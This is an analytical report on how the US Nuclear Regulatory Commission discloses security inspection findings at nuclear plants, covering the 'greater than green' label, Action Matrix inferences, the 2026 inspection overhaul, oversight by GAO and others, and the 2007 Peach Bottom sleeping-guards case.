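| Information | Public in 2008 | Recommended by the staff in 2008 | Public from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a finding above green | No | Yes | No, shown as "blue" |
| Area of security concerned | No | Yes | No |
| Results of the equipment indicator | No | Yes | No |
| Security in the published Action Matrix | No | Yes, in a separate matrix | Yes, in the same matrix as safety |
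| Assessment letter covering both safety and security | No | Yes | Yes |

Readers who already followed the cover letters learned little more about a finding from the label "blue", because the NRC had been disclosing the existence of greater-than-green findings in those letters since at least 2008. But anyone could now see security results for every reactor in the same quarterly display as the other six cornerstones, without searching through letters plant by plant. The plant's column in the matrix could also help readers narrow down which colour "blue" stood for.

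The NRC described the new system as "increased transparency". It gave no separate reason in its announcement for merging white, yellow and red, and said only that keeping specific information about security deficiencies private was consistent with existing policy.

### The disclosure rule now in force

The current rule is in the NRC's basis document for the security cornerstone, in the edition that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the document, the Commission chose to tell the public that a security inspection has taken place and that it produced findings. The NRC does not release details about the nature of any finding or the number of findings greater than green.

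The NRC also withholds the results and official description of the one remaining performance indicator, though the information in the description is largely public. The basis document names the indicator and explains what it measures, and in 2008 the staff had told the Commissioners that the method of calculating it was already public.

In 2009, the NRC separated the basis document from the rest of the ROP's documentation because it contained information then considered sensitive. The agency removed the sensitivity markings in November 2020 after a review found no need to control the document.

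The authority for the rule still dates from 2004. The NRC's web page of cover letters, last updated in October 2023, cites the November 2004 memorandum that approved the agency's guidance on sensitive information. The Commission has made exceptions to its 2004 decisions, first for cover letters and then for the blue and green display, but it has not replaced those decisions.

### What the 2026 changes do to the published results

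The overhaul that the Commission approved in April 2026 changed what inspectors look at and what counts as a finding, but it did not change the disclosure rule. NRC staff had set out the plan in February in SECY-26-0015, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The change that most affects the public record concerns force-on-force exercises.

Until this overhaul, inspectors judged each exercise effective, ineffective or indeterminate. If the plant's defence was ineffective, the licensee received a green finding. Members of the public who saw a green finding therefore could not tell whether mock attackers had beaten the guards or inspectors had found some other problem of very low significance. Earlier failures had received more serious findings, white for Farley and yellow for Vermont Yankee.

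Under the new system, an ineffective exercise no longer produces a finding, even a green one. Inspectors still record what happened and later check the licensee's corrections, and a separate deficiency found during the exercise can still become a finding. The staff also dropped the words "effective" and "ineffective", so the NRC has to change the format of its annual report to Congress.

The staff argued that simulations and time-outs can distort an exercise, and that formal outcomes had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. Vermont Yankee's licensee had made a similar complaint in 2002, but the NRC upheld the finding because the table-top drills supported it. This suggests that a regulator could also deal with an artificial exercise by checking its result against other evidence before rating it. The staff acknowledged that the new approach, which industry representatives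 supported, could look like less accountability for licensees.

The exercises themselves are changing too:

- Licensees may write the attack scenarios, using targets and attack routes that the NRC selects, and the NRC must approve the result.
- A scoring method, which the industry is developing, will cap how many features of the design basis threat an exercise can combine.
- The NRC will stop using exercises to test certain tactics that it considers hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unattended openings, and will assess them in other ways.

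The staff had proposed two exercises in each three-yearly inspection, but the Commission decided to reduce the agency's role further. According to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC will phase out the drills it leads by 2028, after which licensees will run the drills while the NRC observes. Within days, UCS objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that Congress had required this kind of inspection programme after the September 11 attacks. The law quoted in the staff's paper requires the Commission to conduct evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

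Routine inspections are also becoming shorter. The staff estimated that annual inspection time at each site would fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. Two new procedures took effect on 1 July 2026, according to an NRC meeting notice, replacing eight that the NRC is retiring. Under one, inspectors stationed at the plant observe its daily security operations, and under the other, specialists from the regional office choose samples from areas such as access control, training and equipment testing. The staff warned that inspectors might no longer cover some areas at regular intervals and might miss violations in lower-risk ones. A letter reporting no findings may therefore be based on a narrower inspection than before.

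The Commission also approved a new threshold for calling a deficiency "more than minor", which affects the boundary between a green finding and no finding. In the paper proposing the threshold, the NRC's staff noted that they would have to re-evaluate what counts as a green finding in security. If green findings become rarer, the cover letters will not show whether the cause is this threshold, the shorter inspections or better security.

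The boundary between green and blue may move as well. In October 2025, NRC staff asked the Commission to approve a new way of assigning colours to most security findings (SECY-25-0087, *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process*). The Commission had not yet decided in February 2026. Under the proposal, inspectors would rate how likely an attacker is to discover and exploit a deficiency, from level I (least likely) to level III, and how badly the deficiency affects the plant's protection. A grid would then convert the two ratings into a colour.

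| Effect on the plant's protection | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

If a deficiency meets several criteria for likelihood, inspectors average the levels. For example, a deficiency that is hard to observe (level I) but affects a system with a single point of failure (level III) would count as level II. For the effect on protection, inspectors use the most serious rating that applies. Only three of the nine combinations would appear as blue on the public website, and none is red. Rare cases that do not fit the grid would go through a different process.

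The staff wanted a new method because the existing one had produced long internal disputes. They described two cases from 2022 without naming the plants. In one, a member of the public walked into a protected area through an unlocked door, and guards detected the intruder immediately. NRC staff disagreed about whether the guidance supported a white or a green finding. In the other, a natural barrier was so poorly maintained that a vehicle carrying a bomb could have bypassed it. The staff initially rated this finding white. Both findings were finally rated green, which the staff believed was correct, but they considered the work needed to reach those ratings disproportionate. The public website would have shown a white rating in either case as blue.

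## What a "greater than green" rating tells the public

A blue mark on the NRC's website means that the agency found at least one security problem at a plant and judged its significance to be greater than "very low". Until May 2026 it also meant a supplemental inspection. That month the NRC revised its assessment manual, and a white finding no longer moves a plant out of the first column of the Action Matrix if the licensee identified the problem itself. Inspectors review the licensee's evaluation of such a finding during routine work, so a blue mark no longer always means an inspection beyond the usual programme.

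### What the label merges and omits

The public page gives white and red findings the same "greater than green" label, although the NRC responds to them very differently. After a single white finding, a branch chief or division director from the NRC's regional office discusses it with the licensee. After a single red finding, the NRC expects the plant's senior managers to meet the Commissioners, normally within six months, and considers further action up to a shutdown order.

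The NRC also withholds the number of findings. Its *Inspection Findings* page shows only the most significant result from the previous four quarters, so one blue mark may cover several findings. The NRC's public assessment letters leave out the number too.

A licensee could receive the same "greater than green" rating for losing to mock attackers or for a lapse in screening employees. The cover letters also show whether the NRC or the licensee identified the problem, but not how.

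The public record also doesn't show how long a weakness existed before anyone noticed it. The NRC counts a finding from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the licensee, even if the agency decides its colour later. In an example from the NRC manual of October 2024, inspectors raise a problem in the second quarter and the agency rates it white in the third. The finding counts from the first day of the second quarter, however long the weakness had existed.

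The public can more easily tell when a finding ends, because the NRC announces the closure in a public letter. A finding normally stays open until the licensee passes the supplemental inspection, and the NRC may have to inspect another force-on-force exercise before closing a finding from an earlier one. In the meantime, the NRC makes sure that the licensee either corrects the problem immediately or puts compensatory measures in place (Dalton, 2013, *NRC Publishes Annual Report To Congress On Nuclear Security Inspections*). The public can't tell from the blue mark whether the licensee has permanently fixed the problem or is compensating for it with, for example, a few extra guards.

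### Working out the colour from the column

The NRC withholds the colour of a security finding but publishes the plant's column in the Action Matrix, which depends partly on that colour. To see how much a reader can deduce, suppose that in early 2025 a plant has one open blue mark, and all its published results in the other six cornerstones are green.

Under the October 2024 manual, one or two white inputs put a plant in column 2, one yellow or three whites put it in column 3, and one red puts it in column 4. If the invented plant is in column 2, its finding must be white, because a yellow or red would have put it in a higher column. If it is in column 3, the finding is probably yellow, but the blue mark could stand for three white inputs. One of those could be the equipment indicator, whose results the NRC also withholds.

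The deduction is easier under the manual that took effect on 14 May 2026, because three white inputs no longer put a plant in column 3. A plant in that column must therefore have a yellow input.

| Published column | What an open blue finding means under the 2024 manual | What it means under the 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should not occur | White, identified by the licensee |
| 2 | One or two white inputs | White, however many there are |
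| 3 | One yellow, or at least three whites | One yellow, perhaps with whites |
| 4 | Red, several yellows, or a long-lasting decline | Red or several yellows |

When a plant is in column 1, a reader can use the 2026 rules to work out both the finding's colour and who found the problem, but must first check that the finding is still open. The findings page covers four quarters, while the column reflects only open inputs. Since May 2023 the NRC has been able to close a finding as soon as the plant passes its supplemental inspection, so a plant can return to column 1 while the page still shows its blue mark.

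Problems in other cornerstones make the security finding's colour harder to deduce, but not always impossible. Under the 2026 rules, a plant with one yellow safety finding stays in column 3 if its security finding is white and moves to column 4 if that finding is yellow or red. The column hides the colour completely only when safety problems alone would put the plant in column 4. The label therefore conceals least at a plant whose only serious problem is security. By the NRC's 2004 argument, terrorists might choose such a plant.

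The NRC had considered how to protect security information in a combined matrix before the blue display began, and in January 2012 it released *Protecting Security-Related Information Once Security is Reintegrated Into the Action Matrix*. Its later manuals keep colours out of public letters but require annual letters to report any change of column. On its *Action Matrix* page, the NRC says it will provide notes on the inputs for plants above column 1. The disclosure rules in the 2024 and 2026 manuals contain no instruction to delay or disguise the column.

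Outside analysts do not always use this information. UCS's *Terrible Thirteen* ranks plants by their safety and security findings from 2022 to 2024, counting each white finding as five green ones. UCS treated every greater-than-green security finding as white and warned that this might understate the total. The Millstone plant in Connecticut scored 48, from 38 green findings and two greater-than-green ones. If either of those two had been yellow, the public matrix should have shown the plant in column 3 or higher while the finding was open, so checking past columns could have reduced the uncertainty about their colors.

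### The yearly counts

The NRC publishes industry-wide totals in an annual report to Congress. The table gives the number of findings for six years, and how many were above the lowest level of significance.

| Year | Facilities counted | Inspections | Findings | Above the lowest level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Power plants | 217 | 151 | 11 | 7.3% |
| 2012 | Power plants | 196 | 153 | 7 | 4.6% |
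| 2015 | Power plants and fuel facilities | 242 | 138 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | Power plants and fuel facilities | 184 | 168 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | Power plants | 170 | 121 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | Power plants | 156 | 61 | 2 | 3.3% |

The 2011 and 2012 figures come from Dalton, and the 2015 figures come from Tabirian (2016), *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*. The rest come from the NRC's reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

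The two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle highly enriched uranium. Including them adds few findings but can greatly change the share rated above the lowest level. In 2015 they accounted for four of the 138 findings, including one of the two above the lowest level. Without those four, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent. Even the 2012 total for power plants includes one force-on-force inspection at a fuel facility.

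The serious cases in the table include both greater-than-green findings and violations that the NRC rated by severity level, from I (the most serious) to IV. The NRC uses severity levels at fuel facilities, where it does not use colours. It also uses them at power plants for violations that were wilful, had actual consequences or interfered with its oversight, because colours alone do not cover these. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2012 shows that the seven serious cases that year were six greater-than-green findings and one violation more serious than level IV.

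The difference mattered more in 2025. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for that year, the two most serious security cases at American power plants were both violations above level IV, and no finding was greater than green, so neither case produced a blue mark.

### What the share above green can show

The share fell from 7.3 per cent in 2011 to 4.6 per cent in 2012, but that is only four fewer findings and could easily be chance. The NRC reported 11 serious findings at power plants in 2011 and one in 2015, from a similar number of inspections, and that fall is harder to attribute to chance. Plants may have become more secure, or the NRC may have tested them less severely or rated problems more leniently.

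In July 2012 the NRC adopted a new way of rating the results of force-on-force exercises that gave plants credit for strong security overall, and in 2014 it cut the number of exercises in each inspection. The new rating method probably explains little of the decline, since only one of the six greater-than-green findings in 2012 came from a force-on-force inspection.

A rising share of serious findings can also mislead. The share doubled between 2024 and 2025 because the total number of findings halved, while the number of serious ones stayed at two. The NRC attributes much of the drop in the total to fewer findings in cybersecurity, access control and equipment testing, and to a shift towards inspections that focus more on risk and performance.

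Inspectors were also doing less. In June 2025 the NRC issued guidance limiting routine inspections to the minimum number of samples, with more only where a licensee's performance was deficient. A lapse in government funding then halted routine security inspections from 1 October to 12 November. The number of inspections at power plants fell by 8 per cent, but this probably understates the reduction in what inspectors examined, because an inspection with the minimum number of samples still counts as one inspection.

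The absence of greater-than-green findings in 2025 is not good evidence of improvement either. In 2023, two of the 163 findings that received a colour were greater than green. At that rate, there would be about an even chance that none of the 57 coloured findings in 2025 would be greater than green.

The share of findings above green also depends on how readily inspectors record small problems, since each extra green finding lowers it. According to UCS, the NRC's office for the western and south-central states issued more than twice as many green findings per plant from 2022 to 2024 as its office for the southeast. The figures cover both safety and security findings, and UCS suspects that stricter inspectors explain part of the gap.

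The 2026 total will combine findings made under two definitions, because the threshold for recording a finding changed on 18 May, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

### How a total hides a trend

The NRC's report for 2007 combined the results of three years of force-on-force inspections, with a total of ten findings from 66 inspections. UCS pointed out in 2008 that this total could be the same whether findings were rising or falling over those years.

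| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Deteriorating | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

UCS used these two invented sequences to argue for publishing yearly figures alongside the three-year total. It saw no security objection, because plants had already corrected the weaknesses and an industry-wide trend would not reveal which plants had them. The argument for yearly industry totals is stronger than the one for publishing each plant's colours, because the totals give an attacker no way to choose a target.

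The NRC now publishes some of this information. Its report for 2025 charts the number of ineffective exercises in each year since 2018: 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. The agency calls the number stable, and the three-year inspection cycles that ended in 2022 and 2025 each had three. But the NRC visits roughly a third of plants each year, so a change between years may only reflect which plants were due. Comparing whole cycles avoids that problem but hides any trend within a cycle.

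Totals also do not show changes in the kind of problem inspectors find. Of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025, 41 concerned cybersecurity, which the NRC began inspecting only in January 2013. It is fairer to compare the other 20 with the 153 findings of 2012, which gives a fall of 87 per cent rather than 60 per cent. Because of the cuts in inspection, it is impossible to say how much of that fall reflects better security.

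Failed exercises are the hardest results to detect from the colour ratings. In 2012 mock attackers destroyed a complete target set in one exercise, but the NRC reported that none of that year's findings resulted from a failure to protect such equipment. It did not explain the apparent conflict. It had discounted two exercises that year as inconclusive because of failures by the referees, and the target set may have been destroyed in one of those. All eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 led to green findings, so anyone looking only for blue marks would have missed them all.

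## Who sees the details in the public's place

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out whether a green finding was a failed exercise or a minor lapse. Some people outside the NRC can, including members of Congress, state officials and staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Most of them may read the evidence only if they keep the protected parts confidential.

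| Reader | What they can see | How often | What they can make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | The NRC's own account of exercises and corrections | Once a year | The public version |
| Members of Congress and state liaison officers | Reports on exercises in their own state or district | On request | Nothing protected |
| GAO | Inspection reports, staff, and some exercises in person | Usually when Congress asks | Conclusions, and examples without plant names |
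| The NRC's inspector general | The agency's records and staff | Whenever it chooses | Conclusions, without protected details |
| Anyone using FOIA | Records that no exemption covers | On request | Everything they receive |

### The annual report to Congress

In November 2004, the NRC promised an annual report on security, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 made it a legal requirement. At least once a year, the NRC must report to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in both classified and unclassified form. It must describe the results of each force-on-force evaluation and any relevant corrections by the licensee. The NRC publishes the unclassified version as NUREG-1885. It also includes the results of its other security inspections, though the law does not require this.

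The protected version is not always classified. For 2011, according to the NRC's covering letter (2012), it was an attachment containing Safeguards Information, because nothing at the fuel facilities had reached the classified level. The letter went to five committee and subcommittee chairs, with copies to the senior minority member on each panel. The NRC asked the chairs to show the attachment only to staff who needed to know its contents and had been through a fingerprint-based criminal history check.

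The letter is dated 14 August 2012, so the committees could have waited 19 months for the official account of an exercise held in January 2011. Members of Congress can get more detail sooner, because in the same letter the NRC offered them the full report, protected or not, on any force-on-force inspection in their state or district.

The public version is much less informative. POGO (2008) called both the annual report and the cover letters "meaningless to the public", partly because the report did not name the plants that had findings. Someone living near Indian Point, north of New York City, could read that most plants were well protected but learn nothing about that one. For 2008, the NRC discussed the results at the two fuel facilities only in the protected version. The public version could also be slow to appear. UCS found that in early September 2008 the NRC's website still had the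 report for 2006 but not the one for 2007, which was dated July.

The NRC writes both versions of the annual report on its own inspections, which limits their value as a check on the agency. A committee member who compares them can judge whether the public totals give a fair picture. But a committee that relies on the annual report alone has no separate evidence that the inspectors rated the problems correctly.

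### State officials and other agencies

The NRC said in 2004 that it would keep informing state officials. Its 2012 letter extends the offer of force-on-force reports to State Liaison Officers, whom governors appoint to deal with the agency. The offer applies "as appropriate" and under existing protocols, so a state may have to ask, and its officer may not share protected details with residents.

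The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, mentioned these contacts in 2008 when it argued that the NRC was already open enough. In the same consultation, according to the NRC's staff, members of the public complained that they learned about security at their local plant only from the news media or the "rumor mill". Both accounts could be accurate, because state officials may know a lot about a plant but not be free to tell the people who live near it.

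Other federal agencies also see many of the details, but checking the NRC's ratings is not their job. The Department of Homeland Security began its own security reviews of nuclear sites in 2005 and had completed 14 by that December, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The FBI and the NRC joined these reviews, which concentrated on security "outside the fence". The department relied on the NRC for everything inside it.

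### GAO's 2003 review

In September 2003, eleven months before the NRC withdrew its security results, GAO showed what an outside reviewer with access could add. Two members of the House, John Dingell and Edward Markey, had asked GAO to examine the NRC's oversight of security. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) therefore does not assess whether any particular plant was secure.

GAO studied the routine inspections from January 2000 to September 2001 and the force-on-force exercises since 1991. It read 49 inspection reports that contained findings and 80 exercise reports, and recorded details of the exercises on a standard form so it could count them. It also visited three plants and interviewed inspectors, NRC officials and licensees.

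Its main criticism concerned "non-cited violations". When inspectors judged a breach to be of very low significance, they usually recorded it, the licensee added it to its own list of problems to fix, and the NRC treated the matter as closed. The licensee did not have to explain the breach in writing, and inspectors did not routinely check the repair. A breach could qualify if the problem had not come up more than twice in the past year, or if it had no direct, immediate harmful consequences. In 2000 and 2001 the NRC issued 72 non-cited security violations and no cited ones.

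GAO thought that some of the 72 were serious. It described four problems at three plants, which it did not name:

- An inspector found a guard who had been asleep on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC did not cite the violation, because nobody had attacked the plant in that time and inspectors had not found guards there sleeping more than twice in the past year.
- A security officer falsified logs to show that he had checked doors and barriers in a vital area, which contains equipment needed to protect the public. He had been elsewhere in the plant, and he was the area's only protection during a security upgrade.
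- Guards did not search several people after a walk-through detector and a hand-held scanner had both picked up metal in their clothing. They then let them move around the protected area without an escort.
- At the same plant, an inspector found disabled tamper alarms on a door to a vital area. The only compensatory measure was a guard who checked the door once in each 12-hour shift.

On its public website, the NRC rated the plant with the sleeping guard as "meeting security objectives" for that period. It gave the same rating to the plant where guards had skipped the searches. GAO accepted that the inspectors had followed the NRC's guidance but objected to the guidance itself, which let them treat a problem as trivial because no attacker had happened to exploit it.

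GAO's four examples show that a serious lapse could receive the lowest rating, but not how often this happened, because GAO did not say how many of the other violations it considered serious. The comparison between 72 and zero also makes the NRC look more lenient than it was. Farley's white finding, for example, did not involve a violation, so neither count would include it.

The exercises had a different weakness in that plants prepared for them. In at least 45 of the 80, the guards had received extra training or the plant had added guards, barriers or defensive positions.

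| Defence used in the exercises | Plants | Lost at least one exercise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As described in the security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |

The plants that strengthened their defences may have differed in other ways, so the preparation may not explain the whole gap. But a licensee could remove the added defences afterwards, and the NRC could not object because they were not part of the approved plan. A good result might therefore be weak evidence of how well the plant was defended on an ordinary day.

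The attackers were also weaker than they could have been. The official in charge of the exercises told GAO that the NRC had left some capabilities in the design basis threat out of the exercises because including them would have led to too many defeats, and perhaps to the end of the programme. People who saw only the colour of a finding could not have known that the NRC had made the test easier for that reason.

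### The NRC's reply

Diaz, the NRC's chairman, answered a draft of the review in a letter on 7 August 2003. He called the criticism of non-cited violations "a serious misrepresentation". He wrote that the problems were relatively minor and that the NRC had found them before GAO began its work. He argued that this lighter treatment encouraged licensees to find and fix their own faults, and said that inspectors later checked a sample of the repairs.

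GAO pointed out that NRC inspectors, not the licensees, had found the problems in the cases it cited. The NRC sampled corrections only every two years and drew on all kinds, including safety and emergency planning, so a sample might not include any security repairs. The sampling was also part of the inspection programme that the NRC had suspended after the September 2001 attacks.

Diaz wrote again in October to Dingell, Markey and the head of GAO. He said GAO had drawn broad conclusions from what the NRC was by then calling "relatively minor, isolated problems". He also complained that GAO had concentrated on the period before the attacks. The NRC had since completed 11 trial exercises, its inspectors were spending more hours at plants, and the industry reported hiring about 2,000 more security officers.

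That is a fair point about how well the plants were guarded in 2003, but the criticism of the ratings still applies, because the NRC kept the practice. In its annual report for 2011, the NRC said it still usually treated violations behind green findings as non-cited if the licensee had put them on its list of corrections.

The two agencies agreed about what had happened at the plants but disagreed about whether it was minor. Readers of GAO's review can form their own opinion, because most people have a view on how much it matters if a guard at a nuclear plant falls asleep. Under the present rules, the public would probably see the sleeping guard only as one green finding in a cover letter, and could not tell the incident from a lapse that really was trivial.

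### GAO's later reviews

GAO returned to the subject on 14 September 2004, the day after the NRC reissued its announcement about withholding security results, when GAO's Jim Wells testified to a House subcommittee. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wells (2004) said that the NRC had restarted routine inspections and planned to hold exercises at each plant every three years instead of about every eight. He also said that the agency was still not checking that licensees had corrected every violation, and that it had no system for sharing the lessons of one plant's problems with the others.

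Wells also raised a possible conflict of interest. The NRC was considering using a mock attacking force from a company that already supplied the guards at about half the sites. The following year, the Energy Policy Act addressed such conflicts and required the exercises. GAO had recommended in 2003 that they be required, though its reviews were not the only pressure for the change.

For its 2006 review, GAO watched three force-on-force inspections at two sites and read 27 inspection reports. It found that the NRC had adopted several of GAO's recommendations: the exercises were more frequent, the attackers were trained in military tactics, and laser equipment had removed much of the guesswork in determining who had shot whom.

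At one site, though, GAO judged the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". Attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already stopped them. The NRC ordered additional equipment, kept its inspectors there until it was in place, and scheduled another inspection. The licensee told GAO it spent $37 million on security in the next six months. The plant passed the second inspection.

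In other cases, GAO relied on the NRC's own reports. One site had to declare its whole intrusion detection system inoperable after several alarms failed a test. At another, mock attackers destroyed three of their four target components. At a third, inspectors saw three failures to search people properly, and guards and supervisors told them that one of these lapses was routine and commonly accepted there. That lapse resembles one of the problems Diaz had called isolated in 2003, though one more site doesn't show that the problem was common.

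GAO released these accounts on 4 April 2006, the day the NRC announced that it would begin publishing cover letters. GAO described failures in more detail than the NRC would in its letters, but withheld the names of the sites. A resident could therefore learn from GAO that some plant had performed badly, and from a cover letter that the local plant had a finding, but could not tell whether both described the same case.

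The NRC had some control over what GAO could publish. It told GAO that the draft of the public version contained Safeguards Information, and GAO removed that information. GAO also did not see everything, because the NRC blacked out classified passages that belonged to other agencies, one of which refused permission to release its text. GAO nevertheless described its public version as substantially the same as the classified version, apart from additional details in the classified one.

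Access also let GAO test the NRC's explanations. GAO reviewed how the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, when the Commissioners removed two weapons their staff had recommended including. The NRC said its voting record and decision memorandum explained the choice well enough. GAO read both and disagreed, because the memorandum gave no reason for removing the two weapons and the Commissioners had used different criteria in their votes. The public could not have settled that dispute, because the details were Safeguards Information.

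GAO recommended clear criteria for such decisions, and the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO has no power to order an agency to act, though it can embarrass one. The NRC acted more quickly on GAO's smaller suggestions. After GAO noticed a plant employee making gestures that might have revealed the attackers' targets, the NRC revised its procedures for the safety check before each exercise. It also improved the feedback it gave licensees.

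### The inspector general and FOIA

The NRC's inspector general works inside the agency but is legally independent of its management. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the office can examine the agency's records and begin an audit without a request from Congress, to which it reports twice a year. That makes it better placed than GAO to continuously monitor how inspectors assign ratings. Like GAO, it must leave protected details out of what it publishes.

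Unlike the other channels, FOIA can make the documents themselves public. If the NRC refuses a request and the requester sues, a judge reviews the refusal afresh, may read the disputed record in private, and can order its release. But the judge decides only whether an exemption covers the record, not whether the NRC rated a finding correctly, and Safeguards Information is exempt because a separate law protects it.

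Requesters also need to know what to ask for, which is difficult when the NRC keeps its inspection schedule secret. FOIA has worked better for documents about the policy, such as the 2004 staff paper on how to treat security findings.

### UCS's proposal for a cleared panel

In September 2008, UCS proposed a standing check that would not depend on a request from Congress. The NRC would set up a panel under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside advisers to federal agencies. UCS wanted the panel to include at least a member of a public interest group, a state government representative, a reporter, a congressional staff member and someone from the nuclear industry. Each would need clearance to read protected security information.

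The panel would compare the public and protected versions of the annual report, and could read the force-on-force reports behind them. It would judge whether the NRC had good reasons for withholding what it did, and whether what it published "fairly characterizes the situation". The NRC could include the panel's letter in the annual report, much as its existing committee of safety advisers writes to the Commissioners. UCS thought about three years would be enough to show whether the agency was meeting its aims for openness.

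The public would still have had to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but the conclusion would have come from people with opposing interests. A letter signed by both an industry representative and a critic of the industry would have been more persuasive than the NRC's assurance about its own work. The panel might have had trouble finding a reporter, who would have had to agree not to publish most of what they read. The panel would also have judged the NRC's summaries rather than the inspections, so it might have missed the kind of problem GAO found in 2003, when the NRC's rating correctly followed a rule that was too lenient.

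The panel appears never to have been created. The NRC's staff did not include it among the three options they sent to the Commissioners that November, and they summarised UCS and POGO's position as a request to release all security information that the agency did not have to protect. The Commissioners then tied in their vote on the staff's more modest plan, and the NRC's 2012 changes to its disclosure rules did not include a panel either.

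## Failures the public learned of late

In the ten years after the 2004 decision, people outside the NRC learned late about sleeping guards at a power plant, a uranium spill at a fuel plant, and fire-safety requests from reactor operators around the country. Only the guards' case concerns security findings in the ROP. The NRC withheld information about the spill and the fire-safety requests under related policies it adopted in 2004.

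### The first warning at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a two-reactor plant in York County, Pennsylvania. In 2007 Exelon held the licence and a contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards. Guards who were not on patrol or at a post waited in a "ready room", where they could read or eat but had to be able to respond if called. The plant had set up the room in 2004, partly to strengthen its defence for force-on-force exercises. The NRC's exercise there in April 2006 produced no findings.

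A follow-up inspection report by the NRC (2007) contains a detailed chronology of what happened the next year.

| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | A guard uses his phone to film five colleagues "inattentive" in the ready room at the same time |
| 27 March | The NRC receives a letter warning that guards are sleeping on duty |
| April | The guard shows his recordings to a maintenance technician at a children's baseball game |
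| 30 April | The NRC passes the letter's concerns to Exelon |
| 30 May | Exelon replies that it could not substantiate them |
| Mid-June | The guard tells a supervisor about the recordings, and a more senior supervisor learns the names of the guards in them |
| Late June | Supervisors tell the guard to stop bringing video devices into the plant |
| 10 August | The guard makes the last of his four recordings |
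| 22 August | The NRC accepts Exelon's reply |
| 10 September | A reporter from the New York television station WCBS calls the NRC about the recordings |

The letter came from a former Wackenhut security manager, who said he was writing on behalf of guards who feared retaliation. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he alleged that exhausted guards took naps of 10 minutes or more and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. Night inspections and staff surveys had failed to catch the napping guards, so he suggested hidden cameras in the watchtowers and "personnel staging areas" (the ready room). He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company that the letter existed.

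Staff at the NRC's regional office doubted the former manager. They had three earlier allegations about the plant's guards on file from 2005, including one of sleeping in the towers, and had confirmed none. An engineer also thought the letter contradicted itself, because it said both that guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers and that the sleepers stayed out of sight. Nobody called the manager to ask. He later told the inspector general that he could have named guards who would back him up.

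The office referred the matter to Exelon, as NRC guidance encouraged it to do with most allegations. The office's letter mentioned guards sleeping in the towers "and other areas", but left out how they covered for each other and the suggestion to watch the staging areas. Exelon's two investigators therefore concentrated on the towers and never visited the ready room. They interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team in the recordings, which was off duty. They also relied on the plant's procedures, such as random radio checks and a rule that guards stand up and walk around about every 15 minutes.

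An NRC security inspector doubted some of these measures. He thought supervisors' visits would catch few sleeping guards, since nobody could reach a tower without alerting the person inside. He accepted the reply after a phone call about the radio checks.

The NRC had a chance to check for itself when a four-person team inspected security at the plant from 30 April, the day the office wrote to Exelon, to 4 May. The inspectors toured three towers and found no sleeping guards. But nobody had asked them to follow up the letter, according to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). At least two of them knew about it, though only because one had attended a meeting where staff discussed it.

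### What changed after the television station called

The regional office reacted very differently to the reporter's call. Its staff met twice that day, treated the allegation as a potentially significant safety issue, and had the inspectors stationed at the plant start watching the guards more closely. They had not yet seen the video, and the reporter had given fewer details than the former manager had.

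NRC staff viewed the recordings on 19 September and sent a special inspection team two days later. The inspectors confirmed that ten guards, all from the same team, had been inattentive on at least one of four occasions. Supervisors could not check on them unannounced because the ready room was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. In April, a plant committee had refused to spend $150,000 on further renovations to the room. Exelon moved the guards to a larger, cooler room in July, but the guard who made the recordings filmed three more inattentive colleagues in August.

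The guard who had made the recordings lost his unescorted access to the plant on 17 September, over what the chronology calls "trustworthiness concerns and procedure violations". Exelon replaced Wackenhut's guards there with its own on 1 November. It later did the same at all ten of its nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*.

That month POGO (2007) wrote to the NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, that the regional office had been "fully aware of these problems, and ignored them". It argued that the office should be the subject of an investigation and should take no part in the one at the plant. "Ignored" is too strong, since the staff had met twice about the letter and obtained a reply from Exelon. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which examined the case after hearing from POGO, reached four critical conclusions:

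- The office had judged two similar allegations, less than six months apart, to have very different safety significance.
- It had referred complaints about Exelon's management to Exelon, against NRC guidance, and had overlooked other reasons in the guidance for not referring the letter.
- Apart from the phone call about radio checks, it had not tried to verify Exelon's reply.
- It could have contacted the former manager, given Exelon more detail, and asked its own inspectors to look into the matter.

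In its own review, the NRC accepted several of these points but doubted that more probing would have exposed the problem before September. A regional director supported this view by telling the inspector general that guards still denied any knowledge of inattentive colleagues when the special inspection team interviewed them.

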